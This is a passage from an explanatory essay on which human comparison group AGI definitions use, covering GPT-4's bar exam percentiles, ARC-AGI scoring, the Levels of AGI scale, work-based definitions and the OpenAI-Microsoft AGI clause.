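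### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), which features one of the researchers who ran the simulation, put the score in the 90th percentile.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the percentile OpenAI reported for that score. OpenAI cited none, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who tested GPT-4 mentioned in a footnote to their draft paper that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

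February is an unusual sitting, because most of the people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score on the February chart is about 264, against 282 in July. Martínez worked out GPT-4's percentile in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
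| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The two Illinois rows use charts from just before the state adopted the Uniform Bar Exam, when its own exam was similar but not identical. Martínez estimated the other two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, taking the average for first-time candidates from official data and working out the spread from New York's pass rate.

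The abstract of the paper gives the 48th percentile for people who passed, while the results section gives the 45th. The 45th seems to be right. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, so 69% pass. The formula for converting a percentile from a whole group to its top part gives:

(0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 ≈ 0.45

In the paper's conversion table, the 48th percentile belongs to a score of 300.

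GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of the exam, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But it got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among July candidates, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles. So the choice of prompt mattered more for this part of the exam than the choice between February and July candidates.

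The essay grading had bigger problems. Official graders receive training, use a detailed scoring guide and first grade 30 anonymous practice essays to make sure they agree with one another. GPT-4's graders were lawyers, but they reported no formal scoring guide or training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared its essays with good answers published by Maryland, but the scores those answers had received are unknown.

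Martínez also argues that GPT-4 was in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open, because it had been trained on so much legal text. This objection is weaker, since candidates also spend months memorising law, though far less of it.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. But the figures don't conflict, because they describe different groups. The group that passed is the relevant one for judging whether GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer, though even that group's scores measure how well people do on an exam, not how well they practise law.

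### One scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want to avoid this problem by measuring every test against the same group, the whole world population. They give each question a difficulty level *L*:

*L* = −log_B(*p*)

A question's level is −log_B(*p*), where *p* is the share of all people who would answer it correctly and the base, *B*, is the factor by which that share falls with each extra level. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people can answer has a level of −log₁₀(0.01) = 2, and one that 20% can answer has a level of about 0.7. An AI that reliably solves questions up to level 2 can do what only one person in a hundred can, whichever test the questions came from.

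Nobody knows *p* for the whole world, so a language model estimates it. The prompt describes the test and the people who took it, and gives the question, the correct answer and the share who got it right. For example, one question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his stride and asks for his walking speed. 19% of the students got it right. The model then estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

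To check the method, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a public reasoning test, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for schoolchildren in dozens of countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points.

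These errors should be compared with the error from simply assuming, without a language model, that the full sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR that assumption is off by about 7 points, so the models helped. On TIMSS it is off by about 13, so they helped little or not at all. The comparison is rough, because the paper averages the two sets of errors differently. The check was also easy, because each subgroup was part of the full sample being predicted. Women, for example, made up 66% of the original ICAR sample.

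The models did much worse for some countries than others. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59. In a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost no help in identifying which questions were hard.

Romero and colleagues then used the world estimates to calculate a separate base for each ability. They had expected a base of about 10 for every ability, but found about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. If these are right, one person in 33,000 can do a level 3 task for volume, one in 130 for knowledge and one in four for comprehension. Levels on the original scales therefore can't be compared across abilities without correction. After correcting them, they find that current AI ranks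 higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities.

The main weakness is that nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so the final estimates can't be checked against real results. About three quarters of the people in the original ICAR sample lived in the United States, and PISA and TIMSS cover only children at school. Extrapolating from these samples to everyone alive is a much bigger step than extrapolating from women to women and men. The size of the adjustment also depends on which language model makes it. For TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the children's actual results by 9 points on average, while those from the other four models differed by 43 to 45. The method is a cheap way to get a rough common scale, but the world figures are still guesses.

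### Averages and distributions

A single human score or success rate hides how much people differ. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* for comparing AI with the whole distribution of human answers. They asked 117 people questions from nine AI tests about subjects such as morality, irony and social situations. Participants responded on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of choosing an answer, then rated their confidence.

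On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially labeled "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, and their ratings varied widely. Many people were confident in ratings near the middle of the scale, so those ratings didn't just reflect uncertainty.

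Ying and colleagues therefore recommend collecting many answers from a model and measuring how far their distribution is from the human one, because a majority vote would discard disagreement, including the views of minorities. Their advice applies to testing whether AI is human-like (answers and errs as people do), not whether it is human-level (does as well as people do). In mathematics, for example, there is no reason to want an AI that makes human mistakes.

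Whether an AI performs at human level depends on the distribution of people's scores, not just their average. Suppose the human average on a test is 60% and an AI scores 70%. If everyone scores between 55% and 65%, the AI beats them all. If half of them score 30% and the other half 90%, the average is still 60%, but the AI beats only half.

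## Should AI be compared with people in general?

The widest comparison group is people in general, or at least everyone with an ordinary education. Most people couldn't do most specialised jobs, but without special training they can follow a film, plan a trip, remember a conversation and pick up a new game. Supporters of this comparison think "general" should mean having this range, and that a system without it isn't general however well it does on expert exams.

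### Shane Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg adopted human intelligence as a reference point after first trying to define intelligence without reference to people. His 2008 thesis defined it mathematically as the ability to do well in a vast range of environments, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. But the complexity of an environment depends on which theoretical computer is used to describe it, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) that human intelligence in a human-like environment seemed the most natural choice, because we know it is possible and matching it would transform the economy.

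Legg now distinguishes two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025). Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional work such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories.

The test for minimal AGI has two parts. Testers first give the system a broad suite of typical human tasks and compare its results with people's. If it passes, teams of people with access to every detail of the system spend months looking for a typical task it fails. If they find none, Legg would accept that the system is minimal AGI, even though it might still fail a task they didn't find.

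The search is there because no suite can include everything people do. Suppose a system fails at 1% of the kinds of task that people typically manage. If testers pick 100 kinds at random, the chance that they miss every gap is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a system failed at 1% of the kinds of task, testers picking kinds at random would need to try about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If it failed at only 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. People who look for weaknesses can find gaps with far fewer tries. In 2023, for example, Legg pointed out that the usual benchmarks didn't test whether a model could understand streaming video or remember the next day what someone had said.

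The test is still vague about what "typically" means. In the OECD's survey, the average adult solves nearly all the Level 1 problems but only about two thirds of the Level 2 ones. A search team would include Level 2 if "typically" means that most people get a task right, but would stop at Level 1 if it means that nearly everyone does. A search lasting months would also confirm minimal AGI late, possibly after a stronger model was already out.

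In September 2026, Legg called it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, despite recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, requires a system to match "a well-educated adult". They based their list of ten broad abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most of the main intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals draw on this theory. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

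| Ability (10% each) | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
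| Long-term memory storage | Name someone you met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has narrower parts with their own weights. In long-term memory storage, for example, linking things such as a name and a face counts for 4%, remembering the gist of stories and events for 3%, and exact recall for 3%.

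A grader reads the description of each task, tries the system on it with the best tests available and decides whether the system can do it. Because there is no fixed set of questions or automatic scoring, it is harder for companies to raise their scores by training on the test, but two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and invite people to publish their own estimates.

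Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, not an ordinary university graduate. They didn't set this mark by measuring a sample of well-educated adults. A graduate who can't repeat a rhythm or rotate shapes mentally would score below 100%, so the criterion is considerably stricter than the term "well-educated adult" suggests. A system can reach 100% only by passing everything, while any lower score is an average.

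They also say that the score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. It covers abilities that many well-educated people have, without the combined expertise of all of them, and it isn't meant to predict how much work AI will automate. They reject profit as a criterion, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because narrow technologies like the iPhone also earn billions. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

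In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to current AI.

GPT-5 also scores zero for long-term memory storage, which its total doesn't show. A later system could master everything else, score 90% and still forget each conversation, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. The total also depends on the weights, which they admit could reasonably be different. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights, 63% if memory storage is left out and 32% if it counts for half the total. If its ten scores are multiplied instead of added, the result is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits a rule based on the lowest score better than a sum.

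Psychologists also use "general intelligence" differently, to describe the correlation between abilities and not how many abilities someone has (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer ran the same kind of analysis on language models' scores on four benchmarks. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies had started to train models specifically to reason. This suggests that a single total score describes newer models less well than older ones, but the later group had only four models.

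### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues think earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI lacked solid comparisons with people, so they propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of adults with at least upper secondary education.

Their ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, and would measure it separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10% of the total score.

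Testers should keep the tasks private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. For each faculty, testers then calculate what share of the human sample the system outperforms. A system might, for example, beat 95% of people at reasoning and 30% at learning.

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile:

- A system below the median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
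- A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but a maximum is hard to estimate reliably.

The education cut-off is Burnell and colleagues' compromise between capturing the full range of human ability and predicting performance in real situations, which often depends on skills that people develop as adults and through schooling. The cut-off raises the threshold by an amount that depends on whom it excludes. If it removed the lowest-scoring 20% of adults, the median of the rest would be at the 60th percentile of all adults. If testers instead required a degree, and graduates were the top-scoring 40%, the median graduate would be at the 80th percentile. These figures are upper limits, because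 many people with little schooling do well on such tasks and some graduates do badly.

The comparison also depends on the country, because national results in the OECD's survey differ enough that a system could score above the median in one country and below it in another.

So far this is only a proposal. Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also haven't fully settled how to treat tools. They want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, but if a system looks up a historical date online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

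### ARC-AGI and its human reference

The ARC-AGI tests, created by the AI researcher François Chollet, consist of tasks that people can do without training but that were hard for AI when each version came out. In the first two versions, the solver looks at examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The third is the set of games without instructions described earlier. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

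"Tasks that people can do" can mean tasks that some people can do or tasks that the average person can do. At least two people solved every ARC-AGI-2 task in no more than two attempts, but the average person scored only 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. A requirement that at least two people succeed is easy to meet. If ten people try a task that only 30% of people can do, there is an 85% chance that at least two will solve it.

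*VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI game-playing, reports that ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 in 90-minute sessions, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. ARC Prize did not select them for puzzle-solving ability and paid them $115 per session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), adds that a game had to be "easy for humans" to be included.

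The human reference for each level is the upper median of the players who finished it, such as the third-best of four or five. A system's score for a level is then, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*:

(human actions / AI actions)²

The score is the square of the ratio of the reference player's actions to the AI's, so an AI that takes 20 actions where the reference player took 10 scores 25%. If the reference were still the second-best player, as it was at first, and that player had needed 8 actions, the same AI would have scored 16%. Squaring the ratio also means that a slow success scores little more than a failure. An AI that solves a level with ten times as many actions as the reference player gets 1%.

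A score of 100% is the human reference level, but a typical player would probably score less. Half of those who finish a level need at least as many actions as the reference player, and those who don't finish it score zero on it.

AI results on both tests have risen very quickly:

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 3.0% (o3) | not yet released |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | not yet released |
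| March 2026 | – | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | – | 62.7%, or 99.9% with reasoning preserved (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | 91.25% (Fields Model, a competition entry) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), or 100% with reasoning preserved (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

In the December 2026 results (Faisal 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*), AI scored far above the average person on ARC-AGI-2. It also reached the human reference on ARC-AGI-3, but only in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. Without that setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3.

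Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it was well ahead of other models on that test but only tied with two of them on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results don't show what Anthropic trained it on, but they support Burnell and colleagues' insistence on private tasks with varied formats.

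ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, according to Faisal. That is a big change for a series built on what ordinary people find easy, since most people rarely have to invent anything. One likely reason is that puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI are running out, though in 2026 people still beat GPT-6 Astra by 20 points on the *TuringSpace* puzzles. A team running Legg's search could have used those puzzles to fail that model.

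Other game and puzzle tests use quite different people as the human reference. *VISTA* includes ARC-AGI-3 and three other tests. One of the three used 106 people recruited online, another used 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and the third used one computer science graduate student, the less experienced of two, as its reference.

### Missing abilities

The best argument for comparing AI with people in general is that it exposes missing abilities that expert exams don't require. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored at most 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning from earlier moves and compress long histories. With these settings,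 it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The standard setup may be unfair to the model, but it exposed a weakness in remembering what has already been tried. Exams don't test this because each question has everything needed to answer it on the page. An unfamiliar game does require this kind of memory, and so does a week-long work assignment in which an analyst has to keep track of what they have ruled out.

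GPT-5 scored zero on memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. They warn that workarounds can hide such gaps. For example, a model that can take in a very long text can reread everything that has happened so far. This works for a while, but it comes to require a lot of computation and eventually fails on tasks that take days or weeks.

### Specialised work

The main argument against comparing AI with people in general is Todd's point that employers hire specialists. The average adult can't draft a merger agreement or design a bridge, so an AI could match people in general on every task and still be unable to do a professional's job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they separate human-level AI from economy-level AI, and Legg leaves exceptional work to full AGI. But the work of an ordinary accountant or engineer is beyond most people without being exceptional, and such work makes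 up a large part of the economy.

One reply is that the average person can learn. Someone who finished secondary school can't do an accountant's job today, but many such people could after a few years of training. If matching people in general includes matching how well they learn, the criterion becomes much more demanding and much more informative about work. ARC Prize's definition of AGI and Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties both include learning. But an ARC-AGI-3 player has at most 30 minutes to learn a game, which is very different from learning a profession, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests of learning don't exist yet.

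*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, questions whether humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise instead of copying the human range. That may be good advice about what to build, but a company that says it has built AGI is claiming breadth. The simplest way to check that claim is still to look for things that most people can do and the system can't.

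## Should AI be compared with people skilled at the task?

An AI system that matches people in general may still be unable to do an accountant's job, so several well-known definitions of AGI use people who already have the relevant skill as the benchmark. The comparison group therefore depends on the task.

### The Levels of AGI scale

The most detailed version is the "Levels of AGI" scale from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well).

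| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
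| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

In Morris and colleagues' framework, an AI has to perform at a level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to reach that level as a general system.

At Levels 2 to 4, the percentile is relative only to adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. For drafting a merger agreement, it would presumably mean corporate lawyers.

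In the English example, "skilled" means only that a person can do the task, which is a lower standard than the word might suggest. Most people who are fluent in English don't write for a living, so a system could beat 90% of them and still write worse than most journalists.

Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But the rule requires comparing it with people who can draw, and beating most people doesn't show that it beats 90% of illustrators.

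"Levels of AGI" leaves open what share of tasks counts as "most". It suggests the share should be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. The choice can change a system's level. For example, a system might reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85% of tasks, the 90th on 60% and the 99th on 30%. It would be Expert if "most" means more than half, Competent if it means 80%, and only Emerging if it means 90%.

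In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as Emerging overall. The models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper gave the same rating. Both ratings predate the 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to current AI.

Morris and colleagues think their Competent level best matches several earlier definitions, including Legg's original one about tasks that people can typically do. The Competent level and Legg's definition set almost the same standard for tasks that nearly everyone can do, because nearly everyone counts as skilled at them. They differ on specialised tasks, where Competent AGI has to match the typical practitioner but Legg's minimal AGI doesn't have to do the task at all.

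### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which humans. Todd takes this definition to mean that for almost any job, an employer would prefer to hire the AI. Morris and colleagues place it at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But "outperform humans" could also mean doing better than the typical worker, who is only at the 50th percentile.

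Morris and colleagues object that the charter's definition leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as some kinds of creativity, and implies that companies have to put a system to work before it counts. They prefer to judge a system by what it could do, which might include jobs that the law reserves for people.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a lower standard. In New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), he called AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. In a 2022 podcast, he said AGI could do anything people would be happy to have a remote co-worker do at a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder.

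Altman's descriptions of AGI as a median human and as a co-worker who could become a doctor don't fit together well, because the median human probably couldn't become a doctor. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, the writer Daniel Miessler notes that the median IQ is 100 and guesses that a competent colleague in demanding knowledge work needs about 120. On the usual IQ scale, only about 9% of people score that high. Miessler thinks the more important part of Altman's idea is that an employer can train this co-worker to do anything.

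In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposes the "Turing-AGI Test", which could be run in practice. A judge designs several days of remote work for either an AI or a skilled professional, each of whom gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. For example, the judge might train them as call-centre operators, then give them feedback as they take calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

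Neither side knows the job in advance, which Ng thinks is essential because AI developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published test. He also thinks companies quietly lower the standard for AGI when they claim it is close, and that this misleads students choosing a field and executives planning investments.

Ng doesn't specify how many jobs or people the test needs, but one of each is too few. A system at the 30th percentile of skilled workers would beat a randomly chosen skilled worker 30% of the time, and a system at the median would win 50% of the time. A single contest can't distinguish the two systems. A hundred contests usually could, but each one takes several days of a professional's time.

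A fourth proposal is that AGI should do every computer task as well as the median human who has had one month of training. It comes from a commenter on the forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, who reasoned that most people don't know the rules of chess, but we would expect AGI to play a reasonable game.

A month of training is enough for chess at that level and probably enough for call-centre work. But the median person can't practise medicine after a month of medical training, so the standard for a doctor's work would be close to zero. The post's author suggested "appropriate training" instead, with the AI getting the same training if it needs it. For medicine that means years, which would bring the standard much closer to a typical doctor's performance. It would still be lower, because medical schools select their students, while this proposal would train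 the median person.

METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions, defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months.

| Definition | Comparison group | Threshold | Tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | Adults who have the skill | Median | Most cognitive tasks | Not settled |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | "Outperform" | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
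| Altman's co-worker | People an employer could hire | Median | Anything a remote co-worker does at a computer | Includes learning new jobs |
| Turing-AGI Test | Skilled professionals | As good as a skilled person | Any remote job the judge chooses | Several days, with training and feedback |
| Trained median | People in general, after training | Median | Every computer task | A month of training, or as much as the task needs |
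| METR's definition | Experts | Expert level | Vast majority of non-physical work | Includes projects lasting months |

### The AGI clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on one of these definitions. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement came to include a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the one in the charter.

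In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition does not compare AI with people.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the process. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Three things depended on the declaration or the panel's verdict:

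- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the right to offer access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, lasted until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 either way, so a declaration would have cost it less than before.

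The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give them any criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would decide whether AI had reached human level. If the profit definition still applied, they may not have had to decide that, and their job would have been closer to financial forecasting.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Under it, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032.

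The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the clause was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The panel arrangement had lasted six months.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September 2026 that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether this was a formal declaration. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators doubted the claim. Microsoft would have had a strong financial reason to challenge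 it under the old contract, but OpenAI can now say that AGI has arrived without having to prove it to anyone.

### Why hiring is the relevant comparison

Todd's point that employers hire specialists applies even where AI beats nearly everyone. For example, AI can already win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but an employer can't tell from this whether it can replace the person they would hire.

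Todd also explains that AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, as computers did. AI that can do almost everything people do would add to the labour force, and it could also do AI research, so economic growth and scientific progress might speed up dramatically. That depends on AI matching the people who do the work, not the average adult.

One commenter on the forum post similarly says that everything interesting humanity does is something most humans can't do. The post's author would call a system that matches the best people superintelligence and use "AGI" for one with the abilities of ordinary people. The author worries that if the standard for AGI is too high, people will not notice how fast AI is progressing.

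When Todd wrote in early 2026, comparing AI with skilled people rather than ordinary people made little difference to whether it counted as general AI. Todd's main examples of what AI couldn't do were things that ordinary people can do, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom or finishing a Pokémon game. AI also did worse than experts at novel research and at running a company, but it would have fallen short even if those tasks were left out. As AI gets better at what ordinary people can do, the choice of comparison group matters more.

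### No one is skilled at everything

A typical accountant would be a very poor surgeon or translator. A system that matches the typical practitioner at most cognitive tasks would therefore be far more capable than any individual, and closer to a whole workforce. *A Definition of AGI* requires only the versatility of one well-educated adult.

According to the forum post, this is a fatal flaw, because people are the standard example of general intelligence, and a definition that almost no person meets can't be a definition of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues answer that they don't require skill at everything, since people's abilities are uneven too. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because an individual is skilled at only a small share of specialised tasks, while Morris and colleagues expect to require skill at a very high share.

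If the question is how much work AI could take over, it is fair to measure it against the whole workforce. Employers compare the AI with the candidates for each job, not with one person who can do every job, and a single system can be a candidate for all of them. Calling the result "human-level" is misleading, though, because most readers will picture a single person.

According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI had a five-level scale of AI progress that included AI doing the "work of an organization", a stage that doesn't appear on Google DeepMind's scale.

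Being skilled at most tasks is also not the same as being able to do most jobs. Suppose each job consists of ten tasks, and a system matches skilled people on 90% of all tasks, spread evenly. The share of jobs in which it can do every task is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

To do half of all jobs completely, an AI system would need to match skilled people on about 93% of tasks, or fewer if its failures are concentrated in a few occupations. So a system could easily qualify as Competent AGI, if "most" means 80% or 90% of tasks, and still fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

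### Who counts as skilled?

Comparing AI with skilled people requires a definition of "skilled", and several are reasonable. For programming, the group could be everyone who can write a working program or only people who do it for a living. If the professionals are the best third of those who can program, a system at the 80th percentile of the wider group is only at the 40th percentile of professionals, so it is Competent by the wider definition but not by the narrower one.

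A strict cutoff also excludes the people who perform worst, which raises the median. This is a flaw in ARC-AGI-3's human median, which is supposed to represent ordinary people, but "Levels of AGI" does it deliberately.

A licence or job title is easy to check, but using it to decide who counts as skilled leaves out good amateurs and includes some bad professionals. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on employers' and clients' choices of whom to hire, comparing AI with finished work from paid professionals. Ng lets the judge decide who counts as skilled. That is simple, but two judges could choose very different people and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

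The problem with the trained-median proposal is deciding how much training to allow. That limit is easier to write down than a definition of who counts as skilled, but it is no less arbitrary.

### Tools and time

A skilled person's performance depends on the tools they have. A reader of Todd's essay concluded from this that any human standard is arbitrary. Morris and colleagues argue that the choice of tools should depend on the task and reflect how people really work. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since the car would replace that kind of driver.

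Comparing AI with skilled office workers in 2026 makes AGI harder to reach, because professionals now use AI. A realistic comparison is therefore between an AI working alone and a professional working with a similar AI. The AI loses as long as the professional adds anything useful. This test is a good way to find out whether people are still needed, but it can't show how AI compares with people working without AI.

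Ng's test has this problem too. Both sides get a computer with internet access, so the professional could now use an AI assistant, but Ng doesn't say whether this is allowed. Judges would have to decide before the test, because a call-centre operator with an AI assistant sets a different standard from one without.

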